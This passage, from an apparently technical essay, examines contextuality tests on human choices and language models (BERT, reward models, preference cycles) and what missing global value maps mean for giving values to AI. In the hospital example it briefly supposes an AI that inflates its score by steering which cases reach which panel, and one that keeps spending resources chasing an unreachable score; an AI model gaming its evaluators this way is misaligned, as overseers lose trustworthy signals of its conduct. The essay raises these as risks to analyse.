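By Contextuality-by-Default, the first five experiments are contextual. But none of them passes the corrected sheaf test, which requires a signalling fraction below 1/6 for three contexts and below 1/8 for four. Their signalling fractions follow from the percentages that Basieva and colleagues published. The Snow Queen experiment also fails, with a signalling fraction of 0.77 among the people who followed the story. The evidence for contextuality in human choices therefore depends on which correction we use.

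### Forced choices and coin tosses

One could also object that the instructions created the result in these experiments. The survey software in the later study rejected any answer that broke Alice's rule, so s was at its maximum before anyone took part, and the participants could affect only Δ.

Cervantes and Dzhafarov reply that the design leaves the outcome open. Moving each percentage in the Snow Queen table by seven points, in suitable directions, would make D slightly negative. If the percentages were chosen at random, only about a third of tables would be contextual. The coloured figures confirm that direct influences can outweigh the correlations. This answers the charge that the result was inevitable, but the experimenters imposed the strong correlations, so the experiments cannot show whether people's own concepts ever conflict so sharply.

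In these designs, D also depends heavily on how undecided people are. The data cannot be contextual if everyone in a context makes the same choice, and D reaches its maximum of 2 when the choices split evenly. Participants who tossed a coin for the starter and then chose the opposite for the main course would therefore produce perfect contextuality.

Yearsley and Halliwell (2019), in *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences*, base their criticism on an ordinary probability distribution in which the first choice determines the second. They show that a version of it fits the data of Basieva and colleagues. One choice influences the other in every trial, but the influence can leave the averages unchanged, so Δ does not detect it. They compare this to two coins that each land heads half the time but always match when tossed together. Psychology has no counterpart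 to the physical limit on the speed of signals, and they suspect that no psychological experiment could rule out such influences.

Basieva and colleagues accept that ordinary models can fit their results. In one example, each person starts with an inclination for each of the three courses and, if these break the rule, chooses at random among the permitted combinations. They present contextuality as a property of the data, not as a theory of how people decide.

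The objection undermines the claim that human minds need a quantum explanation, but it does not supply a global section for concept maps. The coin-tossing strategy gives a different answer for the same dish depending on the menu beside it, so a context-free map would still fail to reproduce the choices. But if a panel calls a decision disloyal only because it has just called the decision protective and the form asks for a contrast, we may not want a map to reproduce that verdict.

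### Experiments on language models

Lo and colleagues carried out by far the largest test. They used BERT, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. A typical example begins by mentioning an apple and a strawberry, then continues in one of three ways:

- One of them is red, and the same one is round.
- One of them is round, and the same one is sweet.
- One of them is sweet, and the other one is red.

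The three statements cannot all be true. In each, BERT gave the probability that the first description referred to the apple. Lo and colleagues generated 51,966,480 examples from 866,108 pairs of nouns in the Simple English Wikipedia. Each pair shared five adjectives and produced 60 examples, one for each ordered choice of three adjectives.

By the corrected sheaf criterion, 77,118 examples were contextual, or about 0.15%. By Contextuality-by-Default, 36,938,948 were, or 71%.

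The wording of the examples fixes every correlation, so the contextual fraction is always 1 and s is always 3. Whether an example counts as contextual therefore depends only on signalling. An example passes the sheaf test if the signalling fraction is below 1/6, so BERT must give each noun a probability between about 42% and 58% in all three sentences. Contextuality-by-Default only requires Δ to be below 2.

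The second condition is much easier to meet because BERT often gives the same noun the highest probability in every sentence. Suppose it gives "apple" a probability of 99.5% each time. "Round" and "sweet" then refer to the apple equally often in both their contexts, and add nothing to Δ. "Red" refers to the apple 99.5% of the time in the first sentence and 0.5% in the third, which adds 1.98. Because Δ is below 2, the example counts as contextual, with a D of 0.02, even though its signalling fraction is 0.99, close to the maximum. Lo and colleagues found that their examples were heavily concentrated near this point. Many of the 37 million are therefore probably contextual by a tiny margin, with nearly maximal signalling.

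When Lo and colleagues kept only the 1% of noun pairs with the most similar meanings, the shares rose to 0.5% and 82%. Among the features they compared, the distance between BERT's internal representations of the two nouns best predicted contextuality, although it explained less than 1% of the variation in the full set. A plausible reason is that BERT is less certain when the nouns are similar. As with Alice's meals, the test is sensitive to indecision. BERT also supplied only one probability for each sentence, and the joint distribution came from the phrases "the same one" and "the other one". The results therefore show how BERT's preferences interact with a contradictory puzzle, and are weak evidence about the concepts it uses.

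*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used more natural sentences. Five models with 7.6 to 22 billion parameters had to choose "he" or "she" for a mechanic who tells a customer about a repair. In some trials, an earlier sentence used a pronoun for the customer. That pronoun carries no information about the mechanic, but it changed the models' choices considerably. When the models saw the sentence alone, the choices of four of the five correlated somewhat with gender stereotypes, but this correlation mostly disappeared when the earlier sentence was present.

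This is strong evidence of signalling. Kumar and colleagues also applied the two-question version of Contextuality-by-Default to 180 pairs of sentences, and reported contextuality in 19% of pairs for Qwen 2.5, 22% for Llama 3.1, 27% for GPT-OSS, 39% for Gemma 3 and 52% for Phi-4. The order of the options had a large effect. GPT-OSS showed contextuality in more than a quarter of pairs when the masculine pronoun came first, but in only 3% when the feminine pronoun did.

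These percentages have two problems. First, the experimenters fixed the first pronoun instead of letting the models choose it, so the experiment did not measure how often two choices occur together. Second, the formula in the appendix calculates the correlation between the pronouns by multiplying their separate averages. If those averages are x and y in one order and x′ and y′ in the other, the correlation changes by |xy − x′y′|. No average exceeds 1 in absolute value, so this change can never exceed |x − x′| + |y − y′|, which the formula subtracts for direct influences. The published formula therefore cannot give a positive result for any data, so the percentages must come from a different calculation. Until that calculation is clear, they are not good evidence of contextuality beyond signalling.

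Other studies apply the CHSH inequality to language models. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025) reports that both people and language models violate it. If one prompt contains both questions, each can affect the answer to the other, so a CHSH value S above 2 is not enough to show contextuality. *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025), which introduced a test with ambiguous words, warns that signalling could explain such values.

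*The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026) extended that test to 32 models and about 32,700 trials. In each trial, separate copies of a model interpreted a sentence with two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat". Each copy had a different persona, such as a foreign surgeon or a bus driver. The absolute value of S exceeded 2 in 577 of 1,621 combinations of model, words and settings (36%), and every model produced some violations.

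Agostino and colleagues conclude that no assignment of fixed meanings to a model's internal states can reproduce these correlations. This would be a direct argument against context-free concept maps, but their design cannot support the conclusion. They report that the copies had no shared state. If each copy saw only its own persona, and its answer was independent of the others' given the sentence, the experiment meets all the conditions of the hidden-variable theorem, so the true value of S cannot exceed 2, whatever happens inside the model.

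Something else must therefore have produced the higher values. They could come from how a second model call sorted the answers by meaning, from the formula that combined them, or from chance, since each combination had only ten trials. If each correlation came from its own ten trials, a model with a true S of exactly 2 and four equally strong correlations would score above 2 by chance about 44% of the time.

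### Designing a test on value concepts

None of these experiments measured how people apply value concepts to cases. To measure this, a study could start with a ring of three concepts, such as "respectful", "protective" and "loyal", and a large set of realistic decisions about care. Researchers would randomly assign each judge one pair of concepts and the cases to judge. Cervantes and Dzhafarov explain that each person should work in only one context because people who meet the same question again remember their first answer, and may repeat it or deliberately change it.

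The judges would have to be free to give all four combinations of answers. If the instructions required contrasting answers, the study would measure whether judges follow instructions, as the meals experiment largely did. The researchers would instead use a separate group of judges to find cases in which the concepts conflict. Without signalling, the tables lack a global section if the answers differ more than two-thirds of the time on average across the three pairs, or if they differ more often for one pair than for the other two combined. Real concepts may well meet neither condition. Many decisions are both respectful and protective, or neither, which keeps the average down. And if "respectful" nearly always matches "protective", and "protective" nearly always matches "loyal", we would expect "respectful" to match "loyal" as well.

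Signalling must also be small. If each pair differs 70% of the time, the contextual fraction is 0.1 and the corrected sheaf test allows a signalling fraction of at most 0.017. The share of cases that judges call "loyal" could then change by no more than 1.7 percentage points between panels. With 2,000 verdicts per panel, the difference between two shares has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the study would need many more verdicts. If the pairs differ 90% of the time, the permitted change is nearly 12 points. Contextuality-by-Default is less strict, but chance differences also add to Δ, by about 0.08 on average with 2,000 verdicts per panel. By comparison, D is 0.2 when the pairs differ 70% of the time and 1.4 when they differ 90% of the time. Since the two criteria can disagree, the researchers should commit to one in advance and report both.

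Averages over all the cases are not enough, for the reason Yearsley and Halliwell give. Two panels can judge the same share of decisions loyal and still disagree about which ones, as in the earlier example of heads and tails. Several judges in each panel should therefore assess every case, so the researchers can compare the panels case by case.

If the panels disagree about particular cases, the disagreement is an ordinary one on an overlap, and clearer definitions might resolve it. If they agree and the judges in each panel are almost unanimous, every case has a fixed value for each concept and a global section exists. Any contextuality that remains must come from cases that divide the judges. Asking some of the judges again after a few weeks would help show whether they hold stable but different views or are close to guessing.

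Another group could judge all three concepts together, to show whether people keep the same verdicts when they have to reconcile them. The researchers should also run the whole analysis on simulated judges who have fixed values for every concept and the same amount of noise and signalling as the real judges. If the analysis finds contextuality in the simulated judgements, the method is at fault.

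Researchers could give language models the same test, starting a new conversation for each trial. Both questions would have to appear in that conversation, since separate copies that share nothing cannot produce contextual data. Researchers could then compare the model's verdicts with a readout of its internal states taken before either question appears. That readout cannot depend on which concepts come next, so if the verdicts are contextual, the readout must fail to reproduce some of them.

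## What a missing global map means for transferring values

If such a study found contextual judgements, the harm would depend on how an AI used them. Transferring values to an AI means giving it a way to score the outcomes in its world model. A score is often a sum of terms that each depend on only a few concepts, and people who judge those concepts together can supply the data for each term. An AI can evaluate such a sum without a global map. But if it searches for the highest possible score, it may use the local data to calculate a score that no outcome can have.

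### A score that no outcome can reach

In the invented hospital, each of the three panels always finds that exactly one of its two concepts applies. Suppose the hospital likes clear-cut decisions and gives a decision one point for each pair of concepts that differ. An AI that adds up the panels' tables expects 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 points. But if each concept either applies to a decision or does not, 3 points are impossible:

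| Number of concepts that apply | Assignments | Points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 2 |
| Two | 3 | 2 |
| Three | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the AI must choose between a plan it expects to earn 3 points and another that is certain to bring a benefit worth 2.5 points. It picks the first and gets at most 2 points. If it blames poor planning for the shortfall, it may also keep using resources to try to earn the third point.

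An AI that maximises the points the panels award could still reach 3 without improving any decision, by controlling which cases go to which panel, like the clerk in the earlier example.

The gap can be much larger with more concepts. If people judge ten concepts in pairs, exactly one concept in each pair always applies, and each concept applies half the time, then the tables agree on their overlaps and the local total is 45, one for each pair. A real assignment can make at most 5 × 5 = 25 pairs differ, which happens when five concepts apply and five do not.

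This gap is at most the contextual fraction times the difference between the highest local total and the highest attainable one. This is because only the part of the data that no global section can account for can score above the attainable maximum. If the hospital's pairs differ 90% of the time, the AI expects 2.7 points, which is 0.7 above the attainable maximum, and the contextual fraction is also 0.7.

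### Local and true marginals

Local consistency also doesn't guarantee a global section in graphical models, which represent variables as points and draw lines between those that interact directly. A marginal is the distribution of one variable or of a linked pair. Marginals are locally consistent if they form a compatible family, meaning they agree on the variables they share. They are true if they also have a global section, which is a single joint distribution that produces them all. Locally consistent marginals are always true on a graph without loops, as with any acyclic cover, but any graph with a loop has some that are not, which statisticians call pseudomarginals.

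For example, suppose three yes-or-no variables are each "yes" half the time. X₁ matches X₂ 80% of the time and X₂ matches X₃ 80% of the time, but X₁ matches X₃ only 20% of the time. The three pairwise tables agree on how often each variable is "yes". However, X₁ and X₃ can differ only when X₂ differs from one of them, which happens at most 20% + 20% = 40% of the time, and the table for X₁ and X₃ requires them to differ 80% of the time.

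Algorithms often work with the locally consistent set because it is much easier to describe. The number of conditions that define it grows modestly with the number of variables. The number needed to define the set of true marginals grows faster than any polynomial, unless widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false.

A linear program can find the locally consistent tables with the highest total score. For the hospital's points, the highest total is 3, and only the tables of Specker's triangle reach it. These tables are impossible, but they score higher than any possible ones, so a planner that uses this linear program can arrive at them even if no human judgement was ever contextual.

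Estimated marginals can go wrong in the same way. The sum-product algorithm, also called belief propagation, estimates marginals by passing messages along the lines of a graph until they stop changing. It is exact on graphs without loops. On a graph with loops, we can construct a joint distribution for which the algorithm stays at the 80–80–20 tables above once it reaches them, even though no joint distribution has those tables as its marginals.

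An AI avoids these errors if it simulates complete states and reads all three concepts off each state with one context-free map. Every state then scores 0 or 2. A planner that works with summaries of a few concepts at a time is at greater risk, but this may be the only feasible method in a large world model.

### Values that need no global map

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms are independent. If each context C has a table of probabilities e_C and a term v_C that gives points to each section s, then

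expected value = the sum of e_C(s) × v_C(s) over every context C and every section s in it.

If each of the hospital's pairs differs 60% of the time, the expected score is 1.8 points. We don't need to know how often all three concepts apply together, because the expected score is the same for every global section that fits the tables.

The formula still gives a number when there is no global section. At 90%, it correctly predicts that the three panels will award 2.7 points on average, as long as each panel judges a random sample of decisions. But no collection of decisions with fixed properties has an average score of 2.7.

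Local data may not determine the expected value of a term that involves concepts nobody has judged together. Suppose the hospital adds a bonus of 8 points for decisions that are respectful, protective and loyal at once. In one population of decisions, an even number of the three concepts always applies, and in another, an odd number does. The four possible combinations are equally likely in each population. Both populations then give the same table for every pair of concepts, with each combination occurring a quarter of the time. Yet the expected bonus is 0 in the even population and 2 in the odd one. A panel that judged all three concepts together could tell the two populations apart.

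### Comparisons that admit no scores

People often compare whole outcomes instead of judging concepts. A global map for these comparisons would be a utility function, which gives each outcome a score so that every comparison is the difference between two scores. Such a function may not exist. Suppose people prefer a to b by 2 points and b to c by 1, but consider a and c equally good. Scores that fit the first two comparisons would put a ahead of c by 3, so no utility function fits all three.

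Each pair of outcomes has its own local scores, which are correct up to an added constant. Any two pairs share one outcome, so we can shift one pair's scores to match the other's on that outcome. When we go around all three pairs, the shifts leave a mismatch of 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, which is an example of holonomy.

In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed a method, now called HodgeRank, that separates the part of the data that scores can explain from the part they cannot. It chooses the scores whose differences match the judged margins with the smallest sum of squared errors. When people have compared every pair equally often, each outcome's score is its average margin over all the outcomes, including a margin of 0 against itself. Here a gets (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3, b gets (−2 + 0 + 1)/3 = −1/3, and c gets (0 − 1 + 0)/3 = −1/3.

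| Comparison | Judged margin | Margin from scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b over c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c over a | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The remainder is a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 1. The ranking and cyclic parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares, 2 and 3, add up to 5, the sum of squares for the judged margins. By this measure, more than half of the data is cyclic. An AI that adopted the scores would put a above c and treat b and c as equal, although people judged a and c equal and b better than c.

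Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They divide it into the curl, which comes from triangles of comparisons that don't add up to zero, and the harmonic part, which comes from inconsistencies around longer loops that checking triangles doesn't detect. For example, if people prefer each of four outcomes in a ring to the next by 1 and never compare opposite ones, the preferences around the loop add up to 4, but there is no triangle to check. When people have compared every pair, the harmonic part is always zero, so checking triangles is enough to find any inconsistency.

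When the curl is large and the harmonic part is small, a ranking may be reliable only on a coarse scale. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A set of values might likewise clearly rank good outcomes above disasters but give no clear order among the good ones.

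### Cycles in a group and in a reward model

Language model developers commonly use people's comparisons of responses to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences are transitive. Majority preferences may not be transitive even among three people. If they rank the same responses a–b–c, b–c–a and c–a–b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

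Describing the responses in more detail does not help. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if these log-odds do not sum to zero around a cycle, no scalar reward fits the pooled preferences, even when the model's representation of the responses loses no information. For the three people above, each comparison has log-odds of log 2, so the sum around the cycle is about 2.08. The best-fitting rewards are the same for all three responses, although every comparison has a two-to-one majority.

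However, judgements can lack a utility function without being contextual. Each of these three people has a consistent ranking, and choosing one of them at random gives a joint distribution that reproduces every majority. This distribution is a global account of the group's preferences, even though the group has no single ranking.

A stricter test is to add up the probabilities of the statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a". Any ranking of the three outcomes agrees with at most two of these statements, so in any mixture of rankings the probabilities add up to at most 2, the same limit as for the hospital's points. The three people reach this limit. If each statement were true in 80% of comparisons, the sum would be 2.4, which no mixture of consistent people could produce.

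### Preference cycles in language models

Language models make comparisons too, and the evidence on their consistency is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the probability of a cycle fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% for the largest models tested. A utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

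Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether random noise around a single ranking could explain the remaining inconsistencies. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should sacrifice. If a model with a single noisy ranking chooses a over b and b over c at least half the time each, it should choose a over c at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. On nearly every task, nearly every model broke this rule by more than chance would allow. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues compared only answers to the same wording with the options in the same order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than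 a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

These results do not contradict *Utility Engineering*, because a model can break the rule without producing a cycle. If it chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 60% and a over c 70%, its majority choices form an ordinary ranking, but 70% is less than the required 90%. A utility function could therefore describe most of a model's majority choices and still be wrong about how often the model makes them. The two studies also used different models and questions, so they don't show whether larger models would pass the stricter test.

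### Repairs and their costs

When local value data have no global map, a designer has to change the concepts, the data or the standard of accuracy, and each change has drawbacks.

Indexing concepts by context splits "loyal" in the hospital example into "loyal, when judged with protective" and "loyal, when judged with respectful." There are now six concepts, none shared between panels, so any tables can be combined. The map reproduces every verdict and makes the forecast of 3 points correct, but it has the drawbacks of any context-dependent readout. We also can no longer use one panel's evidence about loyalty to learn about loyalty as the other panel judges it.

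The designer can try to split "loyal" into two senses, such as following the family's wishes and serving the family's interests. If one panel uses the first sense and another uses the second, the ring of concepts becomes a chain and a global section exists. Unlike an index, these senses have their own content, so people can apply them to new cases. We can also test the split. In the hospital's data, one sense would have to match "respectful" and the other "protective", so the two senses could never apply together. If people who judged both senses often found that both applied, this split would be wrong. Even a successful split does not settle how much of the value of loyalty belongs to each sense, and the tables do not show that "loyal" is the concept to split.

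Chawla and colleagues tried a similar repair on preferences. Their statistical model contains up to five rankings, picks one at random for each comparison and then makes a noisy choice based on it. It usually predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking. For human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, the ranking with the most weight, 59%, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors, executives and other high-status people.

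But a better fit does not show that each component is a set of values. The method also found several rankings of city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two components and 41st in the dominant one, which is confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the components and that correlated noise could produce similar patterns. In tests on simulated data, their method recovered up to four components well but was less reliable with five, which casts doubt on its estimate of 4.89 effective components for DeepSeek's moral choices.

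**Enlarging the vocabulary.** Physicists have repaired theories by adding new concepts, and Olivieri and Hernández (2026), in *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, tested whether a scoring rule could identify when this is necessary. Each of their 30 test cases includes a familiar law, data from the old setting, a new setting and their overlap, and several candidate changes to the law. The score is the sum of prediction errors, disagreement on the overlap, broken constraints, failure to recover the old law in its own setting, and a penalty for new concepts, so lower is better. For the addition of velocities at high speed, the everyday law scored 3.87, a more flexible version of it scored 0.77, and Einstein's law, which introduces a maximum speed, scored 0.40.

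The rule picked the intended change in 27 of the 30 cases and always identified correctly whether a case needed new concepts or only an adjustment. Using prediction error in the new setting alone also gave 27 correct picks, but it misjudged the type of change in three cases. Setting the penalty for new concepts too high blocked necessary extensions. Olivieri and Hernández supplied all the candidates by hand. Every case came from physics, where measurements can show that a new law is better, and there is no comparable test for values.

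Their obstruction is also a disagreement on an overlap, and new concepts can resolve it by replacing the old law. In Specker's triangle, adding a concept does not help if the old tables stay the same, because a global section for the larger set would restrict to one for the original three concepts, which have none. Sorting the decisions by the new concept does not help either if every panel saw the same mix of groups, because if each group had a global section, their weighted average would be one for all the decisions. A larger vocabulary therefore helps only if it leads people to revise some of their verdicts or shows that the panels judged different mixes of cases.

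Dropping one context, here one of the hospital's three panels, leaves an acyclic cover but ignores that panel's verdicts. Each choice of panel to drop gives a different map. Larger sets of concepts require dropping far more panels. With ten concepts and a panel for every pair, an acyclic cover can keep at most nine of the 45 panels.

If we accept the closest global map, we may have to choose between maps that are equally close. In the hospital example, one map spreads the error evenly, so that each pair differs two-thirds of the time instead of always. Another is right about two panels and always wrong about the third, but has the same average error. Choosing between them means deciding which judgements the map may get wrong, which is partly a question of values.

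The same choice arises with comparisons. HodgeRank minimises the sum of squared errors, which spreads the mismatch of 3 evenly in the example of a, b and c. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of absolute errors, which is less sensitive to outliers. By that measure, keeping the first two margins and putting a ahead of c by 3 is just as good as spreading the mismatch.

A designer could also keep the cyclic part of people's preferences, which scores cannot represent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a preference model that adds a cyclic term to the usual difference between two rewards. With Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, as its base, it improved on a standard reward model by 1.23% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The gain is modest, and the cyclic term only compares pairs of responses, so an AI that has to add up values over a long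 plan still needs a score for each outcome.

Splitting a concept seems the most promising repair when people can recognise the new senses in fresh cases. If the remainder is small, the closest global map is probably good enough. If it is large, a designer should at least record the judgements the map overrides, so the AI can ask for guidance when its choice depends on them.

### Do values need a single global form?

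All these repairs treat the missing map as a defect, but some researchers think values were never meant to fit together in this way. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues describe society as a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Communities have different norms. Fairness, for instance, may mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for an established hierarchy. Courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold these communities together without agreement on values. On this view, an AI fails when it behaves inappropriately for its context, not when it departs from a universal standard.

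Leibo and colleagues contrast this with the assumption that rational people would eventually agree if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Someone who accepts that assumption can treat a missing global map as a sign that people's present judgements contain mistakes. Leibo and colleagues reply that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. They also warn that imposing a single vision could become coercive, because it would discredit the views that do not fit.

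Persistent disagreement between people does not by itself produce the obstruction in Specker's triangle. If everyone has fixed verdicts on all the concepts and researchers assign people to panels at random, the population's verdicts give a joint distribution over all the concepts. If each panel draws on a different community, the panels' tables will probably disagree where they overlap. Differences between communities are therefore a reason to expect mixtures and open conflicts, and only weak evidence for judgements that agree locally but have no global section.

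The strongest reason to want a global map is that new situations can combine contexts. Suppose an AI arranges an experimental treatment that a patient is paying for and the family opposes. The norms of the clinic, the marketplace and the family all apply, and they may never have applied together before. Whatever the AI does gives one of those norms priority. A planner whose actions affect many contexts at once will face such cases all the time.

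Cyclic preferences also leave an agent open to exploitation. With the margins above, an agent that has c would give up nearly 1 point to exchange it for b, and nearly 2 more to exchange b for a. It would then accept c in return for a, since it considers them equally good. It would end up with c again, having lost nearly 3 points, which is the amount by which the margins around the cycle fail to sum to zero. The agent could protect itself by remembering its earlier exchanges. It would also be safe if the contexts never offered all three exchanges, but an agent that acts in every context cannot count on that.

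Leibo and colleagues accept that norms cross boundaries, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and they leave such conflicts to institutions. This answer works better than it may seem when contexts are regions of states, because once institutions have settled every overlap, the local maps always combine into a global map. Both sides can then accept the map and still disagree about whether a single principle lies behind it.

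That leaves the cases that institutions have not settled and those that lie outside every existing context. Courts may take years to settle a dispute that an AI meets thousands of times a day. An AI that works only in a clinic could refer such cases to people and otherwise follow the clinic's norms, so it would not need a global map. Such cases may make up most of the work of an AI that plans across medicine, money and family life. That AI would need a provisional rule for acting until people settle them, and a preference for actions that people can reverse would be a sensible start.
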